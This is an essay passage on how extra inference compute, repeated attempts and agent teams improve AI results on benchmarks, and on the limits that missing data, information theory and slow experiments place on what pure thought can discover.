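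Controlled studies of people, including those that compare them with AI agents given equal time, cover minutes or at most hours, while the claim about slow thinking concerns years. A working year of 2,000 hours is 40,000 times as long as the three minutes a grandmaster spends on a move. If each doubling of time continued to reduce the average loss by 13 per cent, a year of thought would remove almost nine-tenths of it. Nobody has tested this. Errors might stop falling after an hour because the player runs out of ideas, or they might fall faster because the player discovers something that makes the rest of the analysis easier.

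## Do AI systems reach better answers when they compute for longer?

AI systems offer the best available test of what thinking time adds when the mind itself stays the same. Researchers can restart a language model from the same state, give it the same problem and let it write a hundred times as many tokens, whereas nobody can rerun Wiles's eight years of work.

Even a little thinking can make a large difference. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) tested 22 models on 820 new problems that combine several kinds of reasoning but need little specialist knowledge. In one problem, a historian presents a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. The researchers rated every model on a single scale of ability, with about three points between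 the weakest and the strongest. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, scored −0.85 without internal reasoning and 0.17 with a medium amount, a gain of about a third of the distance between the weakest model and the strongest.

Many models let the user choose how much they think. Six of the models gained between 0.62 and 0.92 points when they went from low to high, about as much as separates two different leading models. GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 points from the step above high, which is well within the margin of error. The average gains also depended on the type of problem:

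| Type of problem | Gain from low to medium | Gain from medium to high |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Quantitative | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Keeping to constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Performance improved least on problems that depended mainly on knowledge, as we might expect, since a model that never learned a fact can seldom work it out. But each developer decides how many tokens the "medium" and "high" settings stand for, so researchers have to count the tokens to find out what each extra one adds.

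### Budgets of millions of tokens

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this for 12 models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Their main experiment used three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted five sets of tasks, known as benchmarks:

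- TerminalBench, 86 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer
- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 software engineering tasks
- FrontierMath, 12 expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, 100 questions that need expert knowledge
- HealthBench, 100 medical conversations that the researchers scored against doctors' criteria

They added earlier results from a partly different group of models on two cybersecurity tests. One has 71 puzzles in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated attack with 32 stages.

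Each attempt had a limit of between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When a model's working text exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, although in the main experiment the attempt ended if three in a row were essentially the same. Each model tried every task in the main experiment ten times. In five of these attempts, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many marks it had earned). In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

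The next table compares the usual token budget for each benchmark with the one McFadyen and colleagues allowed. The last column gives the score gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
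| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose little, mainly because the token budget rose by only a third. But on HealthBench the models had over 600 times as many tokens as usual and hardly improved. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, starts from a lower budget and finds a larger effect for software. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent.

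The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam conceal large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result depends on just 12 problems. The scoring is also generous. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model went on to replace it with a wrong one, so more tokens could never lower a score. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer of the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. (Longer reasoning sometimes does make answers worse.)

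McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as having levelled off if, over the last doubling of the budget, it was gaining less than one point per tenfold increase. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the cybersecurity puzzles at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off before the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other benchmarks were in between. On FrontierMath, for instance, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most of the newer ones continued to improve.

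A plateau may reflect how the researchers ran the model. They used one simple setup for every task, and a better one might have produced better results with the same number of tokens.

### Why scores rise slowly while tasks get longer

The length of the tasks a model is able to complete can grow a lot even when ten times the computation raises its score by only 6 or 12 points.

For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity puzzles, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to succeed with the time a skilled person takes. The tokens rose roughly as the human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens. AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one millions and a week-long one billions. Taken literally, these round numbers rise faster than the power law allows,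 since even with an exponent of 1.0 the hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as the one-minute task. The data also leave out tasks that no model has solved, which might need far more tokens.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks that take people between one minute and 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks. The tasks are spread evenly across tenfold ranges, so 25 take between one and ten minutes, 25 take between ten and 100, and so on. Suppose also that a model needs 10,000 tokens for each minute of human work and solves every task that fits within its token budget.

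| Token budget | Longest task solved | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 minutes | 25 |
| 1 million | 100 minutes | 50 |
| 10 million | about 17 hours | 75 |
| 100 million | about 167 hours | 100 |

If *T* is the budget and *L* is the length of the longest task solved, *L* is proportional to *T*. The score is proportional to log *L*, so it rises with log *T*. Each tenfold increase in the budget makes the longest task solved ten times longer and adds 25 points to the score. The logarithm comes entirely from the choice of task lengths in the benchmark. If all 100 tasks took an hour, the score would jump from zero to 100 when the budget reached 600,000 tokens.

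Real models fail at some tasks even when their token budget is large enough, so researchers measure a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. AISI estimates that, for the best models on its cybersecurity puzzles, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon at 80 per cent success from about two hours to about 14. Each doubling of the budget therefore lengthened the horizon by nearly 60 per cent on average. On the imaginary benchmark, the whole increase would add only about 21 points.

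Using twenty times as many tokens made the horizon only seven times as long. If tokens were the only limit on the models, AISI's power law would imply a horizon at least twenty times as long. Something else must limit them on longer tasks, perhaps mistakes or the lack of a good idea. The puzzles are also narrow, so the same increase in tokens might help less on work with vaguer goals.

### Programs that take people weeks to write

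*MirrorCode* tests AI models on much longer tasks. The research group Epoch AI developed it in 2026 with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its code. It can run the original, read the documentation and look at example tests, but it must work out the new version's structure itself. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. The model can check its work against most of these at any time, but on average it never sees about a third of them.

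Many software benchmarks allow between $1 and $10 of computing per task. A single attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the model worked for 19 days without human help. Epoch AI cites this attempt as an example of the budgets it allowed, not of a task the model solved.

The clearest success is gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code for studying evolutionary trees. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to recreate it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. At 40 working hours a week, that is 6 to 49 times as fast. The best versions failed only one of the 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command, so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's strict rule.

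In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first on a programming benchmark, with 56 per cent of tasks solved. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, GPT-5.5 solved 44 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32 per cent, and even their failed programs typically passed at least 90 per cent of the tests. According to the benchmark's paper, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 466* (2026), at least one attempt was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs, and the best attempts at four more scored above 99 per cent. The models did worst on ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and a library that verifies the senders of emails.

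The two accounts disagree about the largest programs. The Decoder says no model solved any of them, while the passages Clark quotes count pkl, a program with 61,000 lines of code, as a success. The accounts may differ over whether a nearly perfect copy is good enough, as with gotree.

All but a few of the original programs are public, so the models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI found that the models recreated several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to recreate others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain most of the results.

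MirrorCode shows that a model can work productively for much longer than one conversation. It provides less evidence about how much each additional hour helps, because most of the published scores come from a single large budget. Epoch AI and METR estimate that the strongest models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent, so the large budget alone does not explain the newer models' success.

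### One long attempt or many short ones

METR had already looked at how much additional attempts improve results on RE-Bench, a 2024 set of open-ended machine learning engineering problems. Its staff thought the problems were far too hard for models of that time, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, and expected the best result to level off quickly as they collected more attempts. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that the line on the graph "never quite ends up bending".

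Performance within a single attempt, however, usually levels off as the hours pass. METR argues that the system can then start again. A short program could run many independent attempts one after another and keep the one with the highest score, since on RE-Bench the model can see its score as it works. A plateau in one attempt therefore need not limit what the same model could do with the time.

In a single attempt, a model often runs out of ideas or stops trying before it has used all its time or tokens. PostTrainBench gives models ten hours to improve another AI model. Some stop after two to four hours on average, although longer attempts tend to score higher. McFadyen and colleagues found that on three of their benchmarks, a model that failed a task had usually started to repeat itself, and at most 8 per cent of failed attempts used up their tokens.

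A fresh start helps because the model may make a different choice early on. If each attempt solves a task with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts and a 99.4 per cent chance in 100. If its chance of success on each attempt is zero, more attempts will not help. Recognising the attempt that worked is easy on RE-Bench and harder for a medical question.

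But when the total number of tokens is fixed, making more attempts leaves fewer tokens for each. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth as many tokens. They counted the ten as a success if any of them solved the task.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
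| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

In the first two benchmarks, the model answers a question without tools, and the answer can be short. In the other three, it has to run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. There, ten attempts do better than a single long one only once each has around half a million tokens or more. This fits the earlier point about serial chains, because ten attempts that all stop halfway through a chain solve nothing. The newest models also gain less from splitting their tokens between attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with a single long attempt.

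A team of AI agents can also divide the work. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked teams to recreate programs they could run but not read. In each team, a lead agent handed out work to the others, of which there were usually about four or five. The teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The single agent never received the same budget, so the comparison doesn't show that a team is the best way to spend the money.

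Exploring and planning were much easier to share than programming. Teams did as well at half the cost when the lead used the other agents only to plan and to explore the original program, then wrote and tested all the code itself. Adding planners kept improving the result, but adding programmers stopped helping once there were four, because they split the code into more files for the lead to fit together. Agents can study different features of a program independently, but their code has to work as one piece. In a second benchmark, though, which supplied an outline of the finished program, sharing the programming helped most.

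OpenAI used a far larger group of AI agents to study the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, found that such a flow can break down. The agents took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

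Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours between them, or slightly more than a century. The computation was mostly parallel, since no chain of reasoning could last longer than 88 hours. Even so, a single model writing 50 tokens per second would produce about 16 million tokens in that time.

The result shows that a large group of agents can make a discovery in four days that mathematicians had failed to make for generations. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether 100 agents would have found the proof in the same 88 hours, or whether one agent would have found it in a century. Like Wiles, the agents started with everything that earlier mathematicians had published about the problem.

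### Who can use the extra time?

AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a system can check its own work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics. RE-Bench provides a running score, MirrorCode provides tests, and mathematicians can use Lean to reject a faulty step, however convincing it looks.

McFadyen and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised its success rate by 25.2 points when it was told whether each one was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Part of this difference may come from guesswork, because a model that knows its first answer is wrong can rule it out and try the next most likely one. Feedback made a smaller difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gain was 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without.

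On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback had no clear effect on whether the models eventually succeeded, probably because they could already test their work by running code. Feedback did seem to save effort on TerminalBench, where the models needed five submissions to get 90 per cent of the benefit with feedback and up to 14 without it.

The models also gained 8.3 points from the larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools or feedback, so checking doesn't explain all of the improvement. Some questions may require more steps than the usual 64,000 tokens allow.

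The other condition is the model's ability. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues compared. On five of the benchmarks, they also succeeded more consistently at tasks they were able to solve, and on four they used fewer tokens. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of individual tasks.

These differences are easier to see with large budgets. AISI found that the cybersecurity horizon of models released over the past year grew about 60 per cent faster when measured with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Raising the budget lengthened the best models' horizon from two hours to 14, and another recent model's from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Those are increases of seven and six times, but the gap between the horizons grew from about 80 minutes to about ten hours.

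With 20 times as many tokens, however, the weaker model had a longer horizon than the stronger ones had with the small budget. Extra time can therefore make up for some lack of ability, at least between models this close together. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less on The Last Ones, the simulated attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours. No observed run completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, and after 100 million, Sonnet 4.5 was still far from the end and had almost stopped making progress.

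## What can thinking not discover without new data?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck on an attack that other models completed with the same information, so it needed more ability. But neither ability nor time helps when solving a problem requires a fact that the thinker has never observed and cannot work out. How often this happens depends on how much a mind could learn by studying a small amount of data for years.

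### Ten years for each picture

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) describes an extreme case. It is set on an imaginary Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars all over the sky begin to brighten or dim, one per second, always by a factor of exactly 256. The changes form a binary code, and they stop after a month and a half, when people have received 4,194,304 bits.

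Each group of 32 bits resembles the next, and the sequence roughly repeats after 512 groups. People therefore arrange the groups as the pixels of a picture with 512 columns and 256 rows. Each pixel has four numbers, while a pixel on a screen has three. Researchers study this one picture for ten years. To avoid theories that merely fit the data, they show talented students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. The two remaining theories are that the picture is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid in which fixed rules determine each new state from the last.

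Then a second picture begins to arrive. Its first 128 bits are consistent with small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict. A third picture, ten years later, contains information about acceleration and forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the next three look much as everyone expects.

The humans in the story stand for an AI and the senders for its makers, to whom ten years on Earth are about five milliseconds. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by "the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still prefer Newton's older theory.

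The same story is also good evidence for the value of data. A planet of brilliant people thought about the first picture for ten years without settling which theory was right, then settled it with about two minutes of new signal. They also had human mathematics and physics to start from.

### What three frames leave out

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the computational physicist titotal (2023) accepts part of Yudkowsky's claim. Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly might be enough to guess that it is a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third could show that it accelerates. Later frames quickly add less, and frame 21 contains almost nothing that the first 20 did not. A larger file does not necessarily contain more information. A 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on is hardly more informative than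 the same shot from a toy camera.

Seeing an apple accelerate is also far from enough to establish the law of gravity. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, including apples. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move just over a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds, which is hundreds of times less than a wavelength of visible light. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity does. On video, two apples fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, so the simplest conclusion is that they don't attract each other. To suspect otherwise, the viewer would have to imagine an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than an apple.

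The camera could just as well be in an accelerating spaceship. This possibility supports Yudkowsky's argument more than titotal acknowledges, because Einstein began his work on gravity from the observation that someone inside such a spaceship couldn't tell its acceleration from gravity.

In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's was even harder to get. Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers found this only through long and precise observation.

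Bayes' theorem shows why thought cannot replace such observations. For two theories *A* and *B* and some data *D*,

P(*A* | *D*) ÷ P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *A*) ÷ P(*D* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) ÷ P(*B*)].

The left-hand side is the ratio of *A*'s probability to *B*'s after the thinker has seen the data, and the last bracket is that ratio beforehand. For an apple falling in a garden, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, so any webcam video of the fall is practically as probable under one theory as under the other. The middle bracket is therefore practically 1, and the thinker keeps its original preference however long it thinks.

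Some of titotal's commenters argued about the starting preference, suggesting that a superintelligence might find general relativity about as simple as Newton's theory because its central equation is short. titotal replied that Newton's formula is shorter, and that anyone simulating a falling apple would use neither and just make it accelerate downwards.

Yudkowsky's claim is reasonable if he means only that the superintelligence would think of general relativity, since mathematicians had invented the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it. But thinking of a theory is much easier than finding out whether it is true. titotal's essay includes pictures of an apple and some grass that turn out to be computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A viewer who confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about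 the world in the pictures.

### Answers that cost too much to extract

Even if three frames did contain the law of gravity, a mind might be unable to extract it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes missing information from information that is hard to extract. If somebody has three siblings and tells us only that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third, because the statement doesn't contain it. In the travelling salesman problem, by contrast, the map completely determines the shortest route, but finding it can take an enormous amount of work.

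A thousand years of thought would not reveal anything about the third sibling, but asking one question would settle the matter. More facts about the cities would not help, because the thinker needs time or a better method. Somebody stuck on a scientific problem often cannot tell whether they are missing data or need more time or a better method.

The essay argues that every inference has to build on earlier ones, so a mind can skip steps only by using knowledge it already has. A mind that starts with no knowledge must therefore take some minimum number of steps to discover gravity, however clever it is. This is plausible, but the minimum might be small, and the essay concedes that nobody can state the problem precisely enough to calculate it. The comparison with route-finding is also weaker than it looks. The essay says that finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities is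 beyond any computer. No computer could check every route, but mathematicians found the shortest walk to 81,998 South Korean bars without checking them all.

One commenter added that the limits may lie far above anything humans do. A given processor can multiply only so fast, but the commenter would not bet on the whole of human civilisation to multiply faster than a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981.

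### Four million bits about the wrong thing

Information theory gives titotal's objection an exact form. Let *W* be the fact that a thinker wants to know, *X* everything it has observed or already knows, and *Y* its conclusion. The mutual information I(*X*; *W*) is the number of bits by which *X* reduces uncertainty about *W*. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss the data-processing inequality,

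I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*),

which holds whenever *Y* depends on *W* only through *X*. To prove it, we can add up what *X* and *Y* together reveal about *W* in two different orders:

I(*X*; *W*) + I(*Y*; *W* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *W*) + I(*X*; *W* | *Y*).

The second term on the left is the information the conclusion adds about the fact for somebody who already has the data. It is zero because the thinker had no other access to the fact. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(*Y*; *W*) cannot exceed I(*X*; *W*). The proof doesn't depend on how long the thinker took or what method it used.

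A similar limit applies to Kolmogorov complexity. If a deterministic program *f* turns an input *x* into an output, then

K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*.

We can produce the output of *f* on *x* by joining the shortest program for *x* to the shortest program for *f*, with a fixed number of bits, *c*, to connect them. Suppose *f* is a mind and *x* is everything it has observed. We also have to specify when to read its conclusions, but the number of seconds in a million years takes only about 45 bits to write. The mind's conclusions after a million years of thought are therefore hardly more complex than the mind and its observations were together at the start.

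Data must be relevant as well as plentiful to help a mind choose between hypotheses. The message in Yudkowsky's story has enough bits to distinguish up to 2^4,194,304 hypotheses, a number with about 1.26 million digits, and the equations of known physics take far fewer bits to write down. But a recording of four million coin tosses, which has about as many bits as the message, would not help anyone choose between theories of gravity. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that a new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that it carries no information about anything with which it is completely uncorrelated.

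Very faint correlations are almost as useless. Suppose each bit of the message independently has probability ½ + *ε* of matching the answer to some yes-or-no question about the senders. For small *ε*, one bit carries about 2*ε*² ÷ ln 2 bits of information about the answer. If the probability of a match is 50.1 per cent, four million bits are enough to answer the question with near certainty. If it is 50.0001 per cent, the same four million bits together carry about a hundred-thousandth of a bit, and even a perfect reasoner would remain almost as unsure as before.

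### How computation creates usable information

These limits seem to rule out too much if taken at face value. AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and became better than any human by playing against itself. The rules and the learning method are simple to describe, but the trained network takes up megabytes. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the network contains almost no information beyond what was in the short program that produced it.

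Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to the assumption that an observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer gains nothing from AlphaZero's training, because it could work out every consequence of the rules for itself. Real observers can't do this, so they define a measure called epiplexity, which depends on how much time the observer has.

Consider every program that can calculate probabilities for the data *X*, and generate similar data, within a time limit *T*. Each program has a length in bits, and a good one also shortens the description of the data, because likely data need fewer bits. Let *P*\* be the program for which these two lengths have the smallest expected total. Then

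S(*X*) = length of *P*\*, and H(*X*) = E[log₂ (1 ÷ *P*\*(*X*))].

S is the epiplexity, the structure that this observer can find in the data. H is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to it. A million coin tosses have a very high H and an S close to zero, because no model does better than a short program that gives heads and tails equal chances.

Finzi and colleagues tested this by training language models on cellular automata. Each model received a row of 64 black or white cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates by a fixed rule.

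| Rule | How the models did | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | learned to predict it quickly | low | low |
| 30 | made no progress | high | low |
| 54 | kept improving with more computing | medium | high |

The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of work to apply. Yet for a thinker with limited time, one produces something trivial, another produces apparent noise, and Rule 54 produces structure worth learning. Patterns in its rows move and collide in regular ways, and a model without enough computing to simulate all 48 steps can use these regularities as a shortcut. When the researchers trained models to write out the intermediate rows, those with enough computing switched to what was probably a plain simulation, which is a much shorter program. Minds with limited time may need concepts that a mind with unlimited time could do without.

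In a related experiment, models had to predict four steps of Rule 30 on 32 cells, with *h* of the starting cells hidden. More training never reduced their remaining uncertainty below *h* bits, because the visible cells contained no information about the hidden ones. Even the computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with *h*, as if the models were testing all 2<sup>*h*</sup> possibilities.

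People can also get more out of old data by approaching it differently. Finzi and colleagues trained one model on chess games written in the normal order and another on the same games with the final position first, so that it had to infer the moves that led there. The second model's data was harder to predict, but the model learned more structure from it and, after further training, was better at judging who was winning. However, epiplexity measures only how much structure an observer finds, and some of that structure may be useless for the task at hand.

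A mind can therefore gain knowledge for centuries without new observations, but only about the consequences of the information it already had.

### Problems that thought alone can settle

In some domains, like chess and mathematics, these consequences are all anybody wants. Such domains are closed, meaning that the thinker knows the rules and can check an answer without consulting the outside world.

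A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code.

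Other people confirmed Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day, without measuring anything. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how they did it. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the result. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

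The proof also shows how little the Kolmogorov bound restricts a mathematician. A short program could list every possible Lean file in order of length and stop at the first one that proves the hypothesis. The proof it found would therefore have very low Kolmogorov complexity, though it may well have great logical depth. The axioms contained all the necessary information from the start. Mathematicians lacked the computation for 167 years, and a program that tries every file would take too long for anyone to wait for it. Earlier mathematicians had already done a large part of the work for Alpöge and Claude, whose proof draws on their published results.

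Riemann also developed the geometry of curved spaces that Einstein later used. He could do this by thought alone, but astronomers had to look at the sky to find out whether the space around us is curved.

Scientists who know the relevant laws can solve part of an empirical problem without new data. For instance, engineers sometimes train AI systems entirely in simulation to control robots. But a simulation only computes the consequences of what its programmers put in, so somebody still has to test the system on a real robot.

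### Waiting for experiments

The writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind could solve scientific problems just by thinking about them. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, he argues that no intelligence could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature. Scientists need many more experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also thinks physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computers can speed up a simulated cell, but checking the simulation against real cells can go no faster than the cells themselves.

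Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Particle physicists already have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. In biology, experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last, so a project such as curing cancer may take a minimum amount of time that no intelligence can shorten.

Unlike Kelly, Amodei thinks intelligence can gradually get round many of these obstacles. For example, researchers could learn from cells in a dish what they used to learn from live animals, or design a better collider. He also thinks biologists are often short of ideas. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that such discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.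 His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. He says people had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

The example is less clear than he suggests. In the 1980s biologists had noticed only odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, and the experiment that confirmed their role in fighting viruses came in 2007. Biologists spent at least part of the 25 years collecting new data.

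A mind that has centuries for a problem can wait for almost any experiment, but it still needs somebody to run it.

### Getting more from each experiment

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares agree that faster thinking can speed up science only so much, because experiments still take time. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare a project to a shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from three hours to 72 minutes, but no vehicle can cut it to less than an hour.

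They expect the limit to be weaker in practice, because thought can replace some experiments and improve others. Suppose a biologist has a million equally likely theories, and each experiment takes a week and gives a yes-or-no result. As in the number-guessing game, 20 experiments are enough if each one splits the remaining theories in half. If each splits them nine to one, a result carries 0.47 bits on average instead of one, and the search takes over 40 weeks. Careful design can therefore halve the time. If the biologist can plan all 20 experiments in advance, they can run them in the same week. To use far fewer than 20, the biologist needs a test that gives more than a yes or a no, such as reading an entire genome.

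Yudkowsky and Soares write that a thinker can also look for a quicker test, combine several tests and separate the results afterwards, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. They point out that engineers already do this when experiments are expensive. Designers of space probes think for a long time and pack in as many instruments as they can, whereas software developers try things out constantly. The Human Genome Project finished two years early because researchers improved their methods, and they mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years.

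They also suggest running many cheap, unreliable tests instead of one good one. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, 100 times as many tests make the result ten times as accurate. But some errors push every test in the same direction. titotal considers whether a vast number of videos could reveal the gravitational attraction between two apples, and answers that the apples might also drift together very slightly because they change the flow of air between them. More videos would measure the combined effect more precisely, but somebody would have to remove the air to separate its effect from gravity.

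Yudkowsky and Soares's best historical case is general relativity. Astronomers first tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of May 1919, by measuring how far the Sun bent the light of distant stars. Yudkowsky and Soares say the wait for this test lasted eight years, though Einstein completed the theory only in November 1915. They think careful thinkers did not need to wait, because the theory already explained the extra turning of Mercury's orbit. This is a good example of finding an answer by thinking about old data. But the data existed only because astronomers had tracked Mercury with telescopes for generations, and Einstein could not have worked out the planet's actual motion by thought alone.

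### Forecasting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, even excellent data soon lose their value for prediction. Small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If an error doubles every *d* days, a forecast that starts with an error of *e* reaches the largest tolerable error, *E*, after

*t* = *d* × log₂(*E* ÷ *e*) days.

If errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend it by 20 days, and each further 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement. Amodei gives the example of three bodies, such as stars, moving under each other's gravity. He expects even an extremely powerful AI to predict their motion only slightly further ahead than we can.

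A lack of data is the main obstacle to predicting how three stars will move under each other's gravity. If a mathematician invented three stars and specified their exact starting positions and velocities, a patient thinker could calculate their motion very far ahead, barring collisions, by keeping about three extra decimal digits for every ten times the error doubles. For real stars, those extra digits have to come from more precise telescope measurements.

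A thinker can still learn how a chaotic system usually behaves. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer who cannot predict the system's exact state may be able to work out how likely each state is, much as a climate scientist can describe a typical July without knowing whether it will rain on the 14th.

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, adds that prediction can have a limit without humans being near it. Weather forecasters work on a chaotic system and still predict well. Sotala quotes a comparison of professions in which the psychologist James Shanteau put them among the good performers, with astronomers and chess masters, and stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among the poor ones. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction again and again and quickly find out whether they were right. People without such feedback can practise for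 years and repeat the same mistakes.

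## How does limited memory cap a long line of thought?

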